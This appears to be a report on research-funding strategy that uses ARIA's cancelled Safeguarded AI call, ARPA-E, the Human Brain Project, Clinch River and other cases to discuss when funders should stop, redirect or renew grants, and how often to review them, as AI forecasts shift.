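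ARPA-E's records don't clearly support the common belief that, under fixed terms, new directors will be quicker to end their predecessors' mistakes. About 70% of projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no significant link between a change of director and early termination after allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length, but with only 25 terminations they could easily have missed a real effect. They also found no sign that losing a director harmed a project, and projects with a new director were somewhat more likely to file a patent application.

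### When a successful project is no longer needed

ARPA-E usually ends a project because the team has missed its milestones. A new forecast can make a project unnecessary even if the team has met them all. Suppose Project A's milestone is to build a monitor that catches 90% of planted sabotage by month nine. In month eight, the leading AI companies release monitors that catch 95%, and a month later the team meets its milestone. Project A would still be rated green on ARPA-E's technical scale.

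In 2015 ARPA-E added a rating for a project's progress towards the market, which comes closer to what an alignment funder needs. But a team can prepare its product well for users who are about to get something better elsewhere. The funder therefore has to ask separately whether anyone will still need the result if the project succeeds. This is the question of default provision, applied to a project that already has staff and a track record.

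The reason for stopping a project should affect what the fund offers the team. The fund has little reason to give another grant to researchers who failed because they weren't good enough, but it has good reason to keep a team that was succeeding at something that has become unnecessary, and to change its task. Project A's engineers know how to plant sabotage and measure whether a monitor catches it, so they could test the companies' monitors instead of building a rival one.

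A decision based on a forecast is easier to dispute than one based on a missed milestone. The team and the funder can both see whether a monitor reached its 90% target, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a company will release a better one next year, and the team may know more about that than the funder. The funder should therefore tell the team what it expects to appear, who will supply it and by when, and let the team explain what its own version would do that the other wouldn't.

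### How ARIA cancelled an £18 million call

ARIA also relies on powerful directors who serve fixed terms, typically three years with a possible two-year extension (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). David "davidad" Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million in funding and runs from 2024 to the end of 2027.

The programme aimed to let people use powerful AI in places such as power grids without having to trust it. In the original design, experts and AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. A very capable AI, kept in a secure environment, would design a control system and supply a proof that the system met the specification, or at least that its chance of violating the specification was below some limit. A separate program would check the proof. If the system couldn't verify an action as safe, a more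 cautious backup controller would take over.

ARIA split the work into software tools, machine learning and applications. The call for proposals that it published in April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set four technical aims for the machine-learning part. Researchers would take existing frontier models and train them further to:

- turn human knowledge into mathematical models, including what is uncertain;
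- reason reliably from those models;
- prove that a plan is safe, or put a limit on its risk;
- train controllers that come with safety guarantees.

ARIA released the money in stages. Up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027. ARIA wanted this organisation to have exceptional security and governance because people might misuse the AI it developed.

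The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened in June, with a deadline of 1 October. It asked for 30 to 50 pages, of which up to 40 could be about the organisation rather than the research. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA evidently knew that the work might be overtaken, since two of the technical questions dealt with default provision. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on each aim, and predict how their measures would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI.

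Dalrymple described the cancellation in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He had told his colleague Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select nobody. He now expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

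Dalrymple says that until then it hadn't occurred to him that they could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. ARIA had hired him to make bold decisions, and he already thought the likely outcome was no award, but he still planned to put everyone through the process. A less involved colleague saw the alternative first. A funder can copy this with almost no effort or expense by asking someone outside a programme, before each large commitment, whether the programme should stop.

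Dalrymple's evidence was that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. In August of the same year, Kokotajlo had moved his timelines later because GPT-5 fell short of what he had thought possible. The two reactions are compatible because Kokotajlo had expected more. ARIA could also make its decision without a date for arrival, since it only had to judge whether general-purpose models would be good enough at these tasks before a grant ending in 2027 could produce something better.

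Splitting the funding into two phases worked well for ARIA. It had put at most £1 million into the first phase and could still use the £18 million elsewhere. ARIA had introduced the phases partly to reduce the risk of choosing a bad team, but they also protected it against a change in the forecast.

The applicants fared worse. The funded teams had spent up to about three person-years in total on proposals for a grant that no longer existed. ARIA had also invited other groups to apply without that funding, and any groups that applied paid for their own proposals. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence. Applicants could reasonably have prepared to lose to a better proposal or fall short of ARIA's standard without expecting ARIA to cancel the whole task.

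The interview also gives only the decision-makers' side, and in their account nobody argues for going ahead. Deciding quickly spared ARIA weeks of assessment and the applicants weeks of waiting. But the applicants had thought hardest about what general-purpose models still couldn't do, and ARIA could have taken a few days to ask the strongest teams which parts of their plans they expected frontier models to overtake.

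### What ARIA did with the money

ARIA kept the money in the programme. In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, published a revised plan, which changed all three parts:

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software for writing models and checking proofs, aimed at physical systems | Wider scope, faster delivery and the extra £18 million |
| Machine learning | £18 million to one non-profit | Cancelled |
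| Applications | Physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, with physical systems later |

The reason for the move to tools is that better general-purpose AI could replace the machine-learning team but makes good tools for checking AI's work more valuable. Ammann argues that AI agents already write software much faster than people can verify it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken people 2 to 17 weeks. When a forecast moves earlier, other funders can likewise look for work that becomes more valuable as AI improves and that AI companies are unlikely to do themselves.

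The same test is also a reason to doubt the new plan. If AI can rebuild a program of that size on its own, it may soon write much of ARIA's toolkit too. Routine engineering, such as databases and interfaces, is probably the most exposed. A common mathematical language for describing very different systems and good methods for helping people decide what a safety specification should say are harder to replace. ARIA will have to ask about default provision again before 2027 ends, and Ammann's plan promises to keep reassessing what counts as ambitious.

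Ammann gives a second, more political reason for the new direction. The original programme aimed to build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers like the one Dalrymple had designed. She now thinks such an agreement is less likely to come in time, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

ARIA also dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems. It explains on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available". If companies had kept their most powerful systems private, a gatekeeper could have been the main way for others to use them. Once anyone could use such systems through an ordinary chat service, the demonstration lost much of its purpose. But companies can change their release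 policies, so a funder that gives up a project for this reason should be readier to return to it than one that has concluded AI can already do the work.

ARIA let the existing application projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few of the best. The researchers building the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. Nobody with a grant seems to have lost it because of the new direction. ARIA cancelled future calls instead, which let it move quickly without breaking promises to researchers.

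Other funders can learn only a limited amount from ARPA-E and ARIA, because neither record shows how well a funder can end a healthy project in its second year when a forecast changes. ARPA-E's figures cover running projects that mostly ended because they did badly, and ARIA cancelled grants it hadn't yet awarded. Staff on a healthy project would have more to lose, and a funder would probably find it much harder to agree to end it after one short conversation.

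In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme and Ammann took over as director. ARIA presents such handovers as a way to avoid stasis, but Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began. The handover also can't have caused the first big change, because Dalrymple cancelled nearly a third of the programme's budget while he was still director. The fixed term may still have helped, because a director who is leaving anyway has less reason to protect the size of a programme.

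The new cybersecurity funding commits ARIA for shorter periods. According to ARIA's current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build. ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches and can pause or close the call early. This schedule suits work that a team can test quickly by trying to break it, but eight weeks might be far too short for a theory group.

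### Testing ARIA's forecast against the proofs of 2026

Dalrymple forecast that general-purpose AI would soon supply many of the capabilities that the £18 million was meant to buy. Two results from autumn 2026 support his forecast for one of those capabilities. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had published in September. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents produced the computer-checked version in 24 days.

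Every step of a computer-checked proof is written in a formal language, so a program can verify it mechanically. ARIA wanted AI to produce similar proofs of safety. If the project had gone ahead, its team would have been less than a year into a two-year grant when these results appeared, and would have had to compete with systems developed on far larger budgets. The forecast was right about finding and writing formal proofs.

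The proofs are much weaker evidence about the rest of the cancelled work:

| Cancelled work | How far the two proofs support the forecast |
|---|---|
| Turning knowledge into mathematical models | Hardly at all |
| Reasoning reliably from a model | Strongly for exact logic, weakly for uncertain quantities |
| Proving that a plan is safe | Strongly for formal proofs, weakly for limits on risk |
| Training controllers with guarantees | Not at all |
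| A secure non-profit to govern the AI | Not at all |

The biggest gap is in the first row. Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, but there is no agreed mathematical description of a national power grid and everything that can go wrong with it. Suppose a model of the grid treats the failures of two power lines as independent when a single storm can bring down both. An AI could then prove that the grid is safe, and a computer could confirm every step, but the grid could still fail because proof checking doesn't test whether the model is accurate.

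Many safety questions also have no yes-or-no answer. An engineer may want to know that the chance of a blackout is below one in ten thousand a year, given uncertain weather, ageing equipment and a neural network as the controller. The two theorems involve none of this. The agents also had human proofs to follow, although the work on finite simple groups exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. AI has also found new proofs this year, so lacking a human proof is probably a smaller obstacle than lacking a good model.

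Even excellent proof-writing AI doesn't train a controller or decide when the backup should take over, and it can't provide an independent organisation with its own board and strict security. That organisation became less important once ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the organisation to look after, but people could still misuse a general-purpose model with the same abilities.

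ARIA's revised programme takes up some of this remaining work. Its tools should help people write and examine models, express limits on the chance of harm and describe systems that contain neural networks. ARIA still hopes to certify controllers with backups once the tools are mature. Its decision to abandon the call looks better because it kept working on the harder problems instead of simply moving its money to proof-writing AI.

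ARIA could perhaps have cancelled only part of the call. Suppose, for illustration, that the four technical aims were equally valuable and would each have cost £4.5 million. Suppose also that general-purpose AI had an 80% chance of supplying the results for reasoning and proof without ARIA's funding, and a 30% chance for modelling and controllers. The £9 million for reasoning and proof would then have bought only as much as £1.8 million spent on results that AI would not otherwise supply. For modelling and controllers, the equivalent figure would have been £6.3 million. On these figures, ARIA should have cancelled the reasoning and proof half of the call and examined the other half closely.

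ARIA had a reasonable objection to dividing the work this way. It had told applicants that the four aims depended on each other and shouldn't be tackled in isolation. A team training controllers would need models to train them on and proofs to check them with. But by autumn 2026 such a team could have used general-purpose AI for much of the proof work and put more effort into the models, so the interdependence was a weaker reason to keep the aims together than when one team had to supply everything itself.

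ARIA can still test its forecast on the parts that the two theorems leave open. Its June call asked applicants for a measure of progress on each aim and a baseline from off-the-shelf tools. If ARIA collected good measures, it could run them on each new frontier model. If scores for modelling physical systems have hardly moved since 2025, ARIA should put some of its unallocated applications money into that work soon, because the programme has only about a year left.

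## Why large research programmes are hard to change

ARIA cancelled its £18 million call before any team had started work. A programme that has run for years is much harder to change because it has its own staff, suppliers and public reputation. These are forms of lock-in, which is anything that makes a funding choice hard to reverse.

Three large programmes show how lock-in forms and what can end it. The Clinch River breeder reactor was a planned US demonstration plant in Tennessee that would produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme tried to build an intelligent machine by improving computer chips, computer design and AI software together. The EU's Human Brain Project set out to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer.

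| | Clinch River | Strategic Computing | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Demonstrate a reactor for an industry expected by 1990 | Machines that see, hear, speak and reason | A simulated human brain within ten years |
| Money | Estimates rose from under $1 billion in the early 1970s to over $3 billion in the early 1980s | $1 billion, 1983–1993 | €1 billion promised, €607 million received, 2013–2023 |
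| When doubts were clear | By 1975 | By the late 1980s | By July 2014 |
| What changed | Congress ended it in 1983 | DARPA cut AI and turned to high-performance computing | New leadership in 2015, then a shift to shared data and tools |
| Later verdict | The government should have gone back to small-scale research in the 1970s | Useful parts, but no intelligent machine | Beat most of its own targets, but never simulated a whole brain |

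In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and Banks studied six federal programmes, including Clinch River, the space shuttle and communications satellites. Linda Cohen explained to Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that they count a programme as a failure if the government learns that the technology probably won't work and carries on regardless. Four of the six programmes failed in this way. A programme doesn't fail by this standard just because its technology never sold. Alignment funders could use the same standard, since many of their most promising projects won't succeed either.

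### Recipients who defend their funding

The case for the Clinch River breeder reactor rested on three beliefs from the 1960s: electricity demand would keep growing fast, uranium was scarce, and the ordinary nuclear industry would boom. Cohen says all three had proved wrong by 1975. *A Matter of Breeding*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, found that breeders wouldn't be the cheaper technology even on pessimistic assumptions about uranium prices.

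The government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years. Contractors all over the country had a share of the work, so many members of Congress had local jobs to protect. In the early 1980s, Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate majority leader, once saved the project by two votes. As the plant's cost rose, the government paid for it by cutting other breeder research, which would have been the most useful work if anyone ever wanted breeders again.

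Opposition eventually came from both left and right. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) argued that the debate had become more about national pride than commercial prospects, and warned that building a fairly primitive design could discredit the technology. Congress stopped funding the project the next year.

Cohen thinks scientists learn from this kind of politics that small projects don't last long, so they try to make theirs big enough to be hard to cancel. A funder that often cuts small grants may therefore cause some of its own difficulty in changing large programmes.

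Recipients can also protect their funding by sitting on the board that distributes it. When the Human Brain Project got into trouble, a mediation committee of 27 scientists examined how it was run. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, the committee found that the project's founder, Henry Markram, and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money. The board's decisions benefited their own projects and those of several other members. Markram also belonged to all the boards that were supposed to advise him.

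### Leaders tied to a promise

Large programmes often win funding with promises that later make them hard to change. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold Strategic Computing to Washington by naming specific applications. Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, thought it foolish to predict them.

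One of these applications was a self-driving vehicle. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how the defence company Martin Marietta had to demonstrate the vehicle on a fixed schedule, so it combined existing techniques instead of waiting for the programme's new research. In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour, four more than its target. A review panel visited the next day, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, called the work "too much demo-driven". DARPA quietly dropped the milestones. It cancelled the vehicle the following April, days after the manager responsible for it left the agency.

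Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University who had no stake in the original plan, made the larger change after taking over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. He believed that AI still lacked the basic ideas it needed, and that spending more on the existing ones would not get it to its goals. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989.

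It's hard to say whether Schwartz cut the right things. He raised funding for speech recognition, which later met its goals. He cut expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), which did disappoint as a general technology. But Roland and Shiman also mention a logistics planning program, added late in Strategic Computing, that supposedly helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. An outsider can stop a failing plan more easily than its founder, but may also fail to see which parts are worth keeping.

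In a 2009 talk, Markram publicly promised that scientists could simulate the brain within ten years. The EU was looking for billion-euro projects that would help its industry catch up with America's, so applicants had a strong reason to exaggerate. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a neuroscientist outside the project said that it might not have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

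In 2014 the leaders narrowed the project further by removing its research on cognition, along with 18 laboratories. Neuroscientists replied in July with an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which more than 800 people eventually signed. They asked for an independent review of the project's science and management. They said that if the Commission refused, they would not apply for the project's "partnering" grants and would urge colleagues not to apply either.

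That threat worked because the project needed them. Its partnering projects had to raise about half of its total funding, as Frégnac and Laurent explain in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger group. The mediators reported in March, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on nearly every point. The project later brought back cognitive research. But in September 2015, Science|Business reported in *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* that the new board still hadn't presented its revised goals.

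### Why people keep funding their own failures

People tend to keep backing a choice because they made it, which can explain bad renewals that lobbying and public promises don't. Barry Staw tested this tendency in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students who played the finance officer of an invented company.

Half of the students chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development. The others learned that someone else had already chosen. All of the students then saw results for the five years after the choice. Some learned that the chosen division had done well, and others that it had done badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

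Students who had chosen a division themselves and then seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. Those who saw the same bad results after someone else had chosen the division gave it about $9.4 million, slightly less than half of the available money. When the division had done well, the averages were between $8 million and $9.5 million, and it mattered much less who had chosen it.

The first group of students gave the division much more money after poor results, which they had to justify because they had picked it, but only a little more after good results. If they had simply had more faith in the division, they should have given it much more in both cases.

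The company had spent the same $10 million in every case, so responsibility for the choice must explain the difference. This differs somewhat from the sunk-cost mistake, in which people carry on because they have already spent so much. A funder that trains its staff to ignore sunk costs may therefore still have this problem.

Later studies have given mixed results. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman found the same effect in 1984, in groups as well as individuals, so a committee that approved a grant may be no more detached than a single grantmaker. In 1993 Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek made seven comparisons with 365 people, mostly about marketing decisions, and found little evidence of the effect. Sleesman and colleagues combined several decades of research in a 2012 review and found that responsibility for the first decision tends to increase later commitment. The effect is probably real,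 but funders shouldn't expect it to be as large as it was among Staw's students.

### Money already spent and equipment already built

Past spending can be a good reason to continue, because a half-finished project should cost less to finish than a new one would cost to build. This argument no longer held for the Clinch River breeder reactor by 1981, when the government had spent about $1 billion and its estimates of the total cost had passed $3 billion. Finishing the reactor would have cost at least $2 billion, more than twice the early estimates for the whole project. A supporter could still have cited the past spending every year, even if the remaining cost never fell.

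Specialised equipment creates a similar temptation. After DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle's milestones, it planned to keep the vehicle as a national test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year plus about $2 million for related projects. Few researchers wanted to use it, and most preferred to collect images from its sensors and take them back to their laboratories.

DARPA corrected another equipment mistake quickly. It had bought researchers special computers for running LISP, then the main programming language of AI, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. It soon switched to workstations, presumably because each laboratory could replace a few machines without redesigning the whole programme.

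Staff are harder to replace than machines. The Human Brain Project involved about 500 scientists, many of whom depended on it for all or part of their work. When it ended in 2023, some had found other grants, but many faced an uncertain future. Its data and software became EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain research. The European Commission turned down a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running, reopened the call three months later after negotiations, and then awarded the money. That may have been a good decision, since thousands of researchers use the platform. But by then the Commission was deciding whether to save an existing platform rather than whether to build one.

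### Evaluators who judge a programme by its own plan

The official evaluation of the Human Brain Project is very favourable. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) credit it with over 3,000 publications, a detailed atlas of the brain and 12 new companies. The project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS.

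The European Commission had asked the panel to judge the project mainly against its own objectives. The original proposal aimed to build a computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", but the assessment gives only the infrastructure as the specific objective. The project had good reason to change its goals after the mediation, so judging it by the new ones is partly fair. But any programme can look successful if it replaces goals it will miss with achievable ones.

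Some of the evidence is also weak. The five panellists came from outside the project but had taken part in its earlier reviews, and the people they interviewed worked on it. They admit that the user figures for EBRAINS don't separate people who logged in once from regular users. (They also describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, while Scientific American gives the EU's share as €406 million.)

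The panel says that smaller projects couldn't have produced the same advances, but comparing the project's results with its own targets can't establish that. The protesters had wanted the money to go to individual researchers if the project couldn't reform. The €607 million would have paid for about 300 individual grants of €2 million each, and nobody knows what those researchers would have found.

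DARPA nearly avoided any evaluation of Strategic Computing. Congress never asked for an account of the $1 billion, and DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but then withdrew its support. A new office director thought that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. Roland finished the book without DARPA's money. It concludes that the programme probably spent its money as well as any government research programme, but that DARPA hid its failure to build an intelligent machine by quietly moving on to other goals.

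### Stopping for reasons unrelated to results

The opposite mistake is to stop work regardless of whether it is going well. Cohen saw this after oil prices fell in the 1980s, when politicians lost interest in alternative energy and its funding collapsed. The US Department of Energy provided a much clearer example in 2025.

On 2 October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced that it had terminated 315 awards, worth $7.56 billion, to 223 projects (PV Tech, *US court rules DOE cancellation of US$7.5 billion of clean energy grants*, 2026). It said a review had found the projects economically unviable or of too little use to the nation's energy needs. The White House budget director had announced the cuts a day earlier, saying "the Left's climate agenda is being canceled" (OPB, *Court says Trump admin illegally blocked billions in clean energy grants*, 2026). According to Ars Technica's *Judge*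 (2026), all but one of the recipients were in states that Donald Trump had lost in 2024.

The city of Saint Paul and several environmental groups sued the department. In January 2026 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department had conceded that the seven grants in the case were comparable to grants it had kept in states that voted for Trump. Latitude Media's *A DC judge just gave canceled DOE awards a path forward* gives an example from an electricity grid improvement programme, in which the department cancelled 25 awards in October, all in states that had voted against Trump.

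The January ruling restored only those seven awards. In June the same court reinstated 11 more, after the department agreed that it had terminated them mainly because of where they were. These were in Connecticut, New York and Colorado, according to Farah and Marshall's *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states* (2026). Together the two decisions cover 18 of the 315 awards. Mehta wrote that political considerations alone don't make a termination unconstitutional, according to NOTUS's *Federal Judge Rules Trump’s Energy Project Cuts Are Unlawful*. The department disagreed with the January ruling and maintained that the awards weren't a justifiable use of taxpayers' money.

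The dispute over savings concerns an earlier round in May 2025, when the department cancelled 24 large demonstration projects and claimed to have saved $3.7 billion. Analysts writing in Resources put the remaining value of the grants at $3.55 billion, because the department had already awarded over $171.9 million in first payments. They also found that the department had given late signing dates for six projects it had awarded much earlier, and had published no cost-benefit analysis.

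Stopping a grant saves the unspent money but loses whatever the work would have produced. Both totals leave out that loss, which matters more than the $150 million difference between them. The analysts estimated that a gas plant in Texas could capture carbon dioxide for about $48 a ton, before transport and storage, while the US Environmental Protection Agency had put the damage from each ton at $190 or more. A cement project would have cost $328 a ton in construction alone, though it might have taught the industry how to capture carbon more cheaply. These projects would have fared very differently in a review of costs and benefits, but the department cancelled both.

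### Which of these problems alignment funders have

Alignment funders don't have to please members of Congress, and few of their grantees own large, specialised facilities such as reactors. A research group can usually move computing power from one project to another. Most of the organisations are young and have no pensioners, factories or local political interests to protect.

Grantees can influence their funders. The field is small, and grantmakers often know the researchers they would disappoint by changing priorities. Some grantees also shape the forecasts that funders rely on, as Greenblatt does for Coefficient Giving. This can make the work of his employer, Redwood Research, harder to question, even if he does nothing improper.

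The small number of funders makes it harder for Coefficient's staff to end a grant, because they know that doing so may close an organisation that has no other large funder. It also makes ending the grant easier, because such an organisation has little power to resist. The signatories of the Human Brain Project letter could threaten a boycott because many had laboratories and funding of their own, but a researcher who thinks Coefficient is backing the wrong agenda may well need its next grant. Coefficient will therefore probably hear fewer complaints than the European Commission did, even if it makes as many mistakes.

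Public promises can also make it harder for a funder to change a decision. If Coefficient came to doubt Resolution's research, it would have to disappoint the staff and also reverse one of its best-known decisions.

Careers are probably the main reason alignment research programmes are hard to change. Someone who has spent six years on one theory has skills, friends and a reputation that depend on it, and may honestly read each new forecast as another reason to continue. But this doesn't always stop people from changing course. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up much of its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. Its members kept their jobs, which must have made the decision easier. A small non-profit that exists to pursue one idea has more to lose by abandoning it.

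Alignment funders can also make the opposite mistake, and their grantees have less protection from it because the constitutional rule that Mehta applied doesn't bind private foundations. When FTX collapsed in 2022, some grantees of its charitable fund lost money they were counting on, regardless of the quality of their work. A grantmaker can also use a forecast as an excuse to end work they never liked.

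### What a funder can do about it

The best-supported remedy is to have someone other than the original grantmaker decide on renewal. Staw's students allocated much less money to a failing division when someone else had chosen it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found a similar pattern where real money was involved. Over nine years, the 132 Californian banks they followed wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. ARPA-E ended too few projects to show whether new directors have a similar effect.

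This remedy can backfire if staff see it as a punishment. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that gave risky borrowers closer monitoring and sometimes a new loan officer. This reduced overcommitment to those borrowers, but it also made loan officers slower to admit that a client had become risky. The example fund should therefore give every large renewal to a new grantmaker, not only the troubled ones, so that nobody can keep a project by hiding bad news. The original grantmaker should still write up the facts and answer questions, because the new one could easily miss something valuable. A fund with only a few staff could swap renewals with another foundation.

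Funders can also make criticism safer. The Human Brain Project's reforms came after people who didn't need its money criticised it, though this is only one case. Before renewing a large grant, the example fund could pay two researchers who don't depend on it, perhaps a university professor and someone at an AI company, to argue for spending the money elsewhere. It should choose people with no rival proposal of their own and let the grantee reply.

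A programme seeking renewal should also have to beat the best alternative use of the money, not just meet its own targets. Suppose Project B, the theory programme, has met every milestone and its team requests another $10 million. The reviewer should compare that request with the strongest proposal the fund would have to reject to pay for it. The evidence for making this comparison is mostly the experience of programmes that skipped it, but it takes little effort and follows from the aim of doing the most good with the money.

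Cohen proposes keeping science and technology development in separate institutions, because the hardest trade-offs in government happen within a single budget. At Clinch River and in the space shuttle programme, overruns on the big project consumed money for research. The example fund could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by not letting Project A pay for an overrun with money meant for B. It could still move money between them after a new forecast, but only by a deliberate decision.

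The Department of Energy case suggests a check against the opposite mistake. Before stopping a grant, the funder should write down the reason and apply it to every comparable grant. If the example fund wants to end Project B because theory will come too late, it has to explain why it would keep Project C, the training programme, which scores only one point higher under early arrival. One good reason might be that C can be stopped between cohorts. If the fund has no good reason, it probably objects to B for something other than the forecast.

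Roland and Shiman would also require a review after any very large programme ends. Nobody has shown that such reviews improve later decisions, but without them a funder can drop a failed goal and learn nothing from it. The funder should set aside money for the review, and promise to publish it, before the programme begins. Once the results are in, the funder may see the same risk that DARPA saw in any verdict, good or bad.

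## How often to review, and what should set off a review

How often a funder should review its grants depends on how much time a review takes from the funder and its grantees, and on how fast the portfolio goes out of date. A funder that seldom reviews its grants will keep paying for research that has lost its value, while constant reviews will leave it little time to make new grants and force grantees to spend weeks writing reports instead of doing research.

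### A formula for the interval

Suppose a review costs *c* million dollars and brings the portfolio fully up to date. The portfolio then gradually falls behind the best one available. The loss starts at zero and grows at a steady rate *k*, so after *s* years the fund is losing *ks* million dollars a year. If the fund waits *t* years before the next review, the losses add up to *kt*²/2, which is *kt*/2 per year. The reviews themselves cost *c*/*t* per year, so

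yearly cost = *c*/*t* + *kt*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*t* = √(2*c*/*k*)

If a review costs the example fund $0.5 million and *k* is $4 million per year per year, *t* is √(1/4) years, or six months. The fund then spends $1 million a year on reviews and loses another $1 million to outdated grants. If *k* is four times as large, the fund should review every three months.

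With *k* at $4 million, a fund that hasn't reviewed its portfolio for a year is losing about 7% of the roughly $60 million it plans to spend this year. Ignoring METR's report would cost less, under 3% with square-root returns. But a portfolio also goes out of date for other reasons. A company may release a tool that makes Project D unnecessary, or someone may apply with a better idea than any of the four projects.

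The assumption that the expected loss grows steadily has some basis. With diminishing returns, an error twice as large in dividing the money causes roughly four times the loss. A sound forecaster's revisions go in unpredictable directions and partly cancel out, so a forecast typically moves only twice as far in four times as long. The expected loss is therefore four times as large after four times as long, as the formula assumes. It also follows that if forecasts start moving twice as far in a typical month, *k* quadruples and the fund should review twice as often.

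The fund doesn't need to know *c* or *k* precisely. If it misjudges *k* by a factor of two, its yearly cost will be only about 6% higher than necessary. Reviewing every three months or every twelve, when six is best, costs 25% more.

The formula leaves out the disruption to grantees, who may stop taking risks or start looking for other jobs when a review approaches. If this raises the full cost of a review from $0.5 million to $2 million, the best interval doubles to a year. The formula also doesn't account for money the fund has already promised, which a review can't move. If contracts cover three-quarters of the portfolio, a review can prevent only a quarter of the loss, which also doubles the interval.

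Funders can ask grantees how much trouble their reviews cause. In July 2024 GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, sent an anonymous survey to 55 people who had been through its grant investigations. The 32 who replied rated their satisfaction with the process at an average of 4.2 out of 5. Only two of them came from organisations that hadn't received a grant, so the average may be too high.

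### Three schedules

A single interval can't suit every decision. Asking whether Project A's monitor works takes an hour or two, while asking whether the fund should be paying for monitors at all could take weeks. The example fund could use three schedules:

| Review | What the fund asks | How often | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress check | Is the project working, and does anyone still need it? | Every three months for tools, every six for theory | Milestones, budgets, early endings |
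| Portfolio revision | How should we divide the money we haven't promised? | Every six months | Shares, new grants, renewals |
| Strategy review | Are we using the right forecasts and funding the right kinds of work? | Every year | Scores, spending rate, triggers |

ARPA-E's directors rate every project quarterly, but alignment funders' schedules vary much more. According to 80,000 Hours, a grantmaker might talk to a grantee once a year or every other week. It has also heard several stories of grantmakers who thought they had warned a struggling grantee, but the grantee was shocked when the funding wasn't renewed. A grantmaker should therefore send a short written verdict after each check.

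As part of the check, the funder should also ask whether the grantee would still choose the same project. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which follows up a blogger's small grants programme, describes two grantees who gave up their projects without waiting for the funder to decide. One team was writing software to check the design of drug trials, but switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 changed its AI timelines. Another researcher returned his grant after finding that his project would need more money than the programme could realistically provide. A larger organisation with salaries to pay will find it harder to give up a project, so the funder should make clear that an honest answer won't automatically cost it the rest of the money.

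Revising a portfolio every six months is more frequent than some funders' main grant rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announces main rounds yearly, with Speculation Grants in between, and Manifund has run its AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts about every four months in 2026, so a fund that revises its portfolio every six months will sometimes have two of these updates to consider at once, and they may partly cancel out.

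Renewals should fall on the same two dates where possible, so that they compete with each other and with new applications. Shorter first grants make this easier. Coefficient Giving typically starts AI governance projects with one or two years of funding, at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and then considers a renewal, according to its *Request for Proposals*. If a project succeeds early, Coefficient may add money before the first grant ends. Such top-ups shouldn't have to wait for the next portfolio revision.

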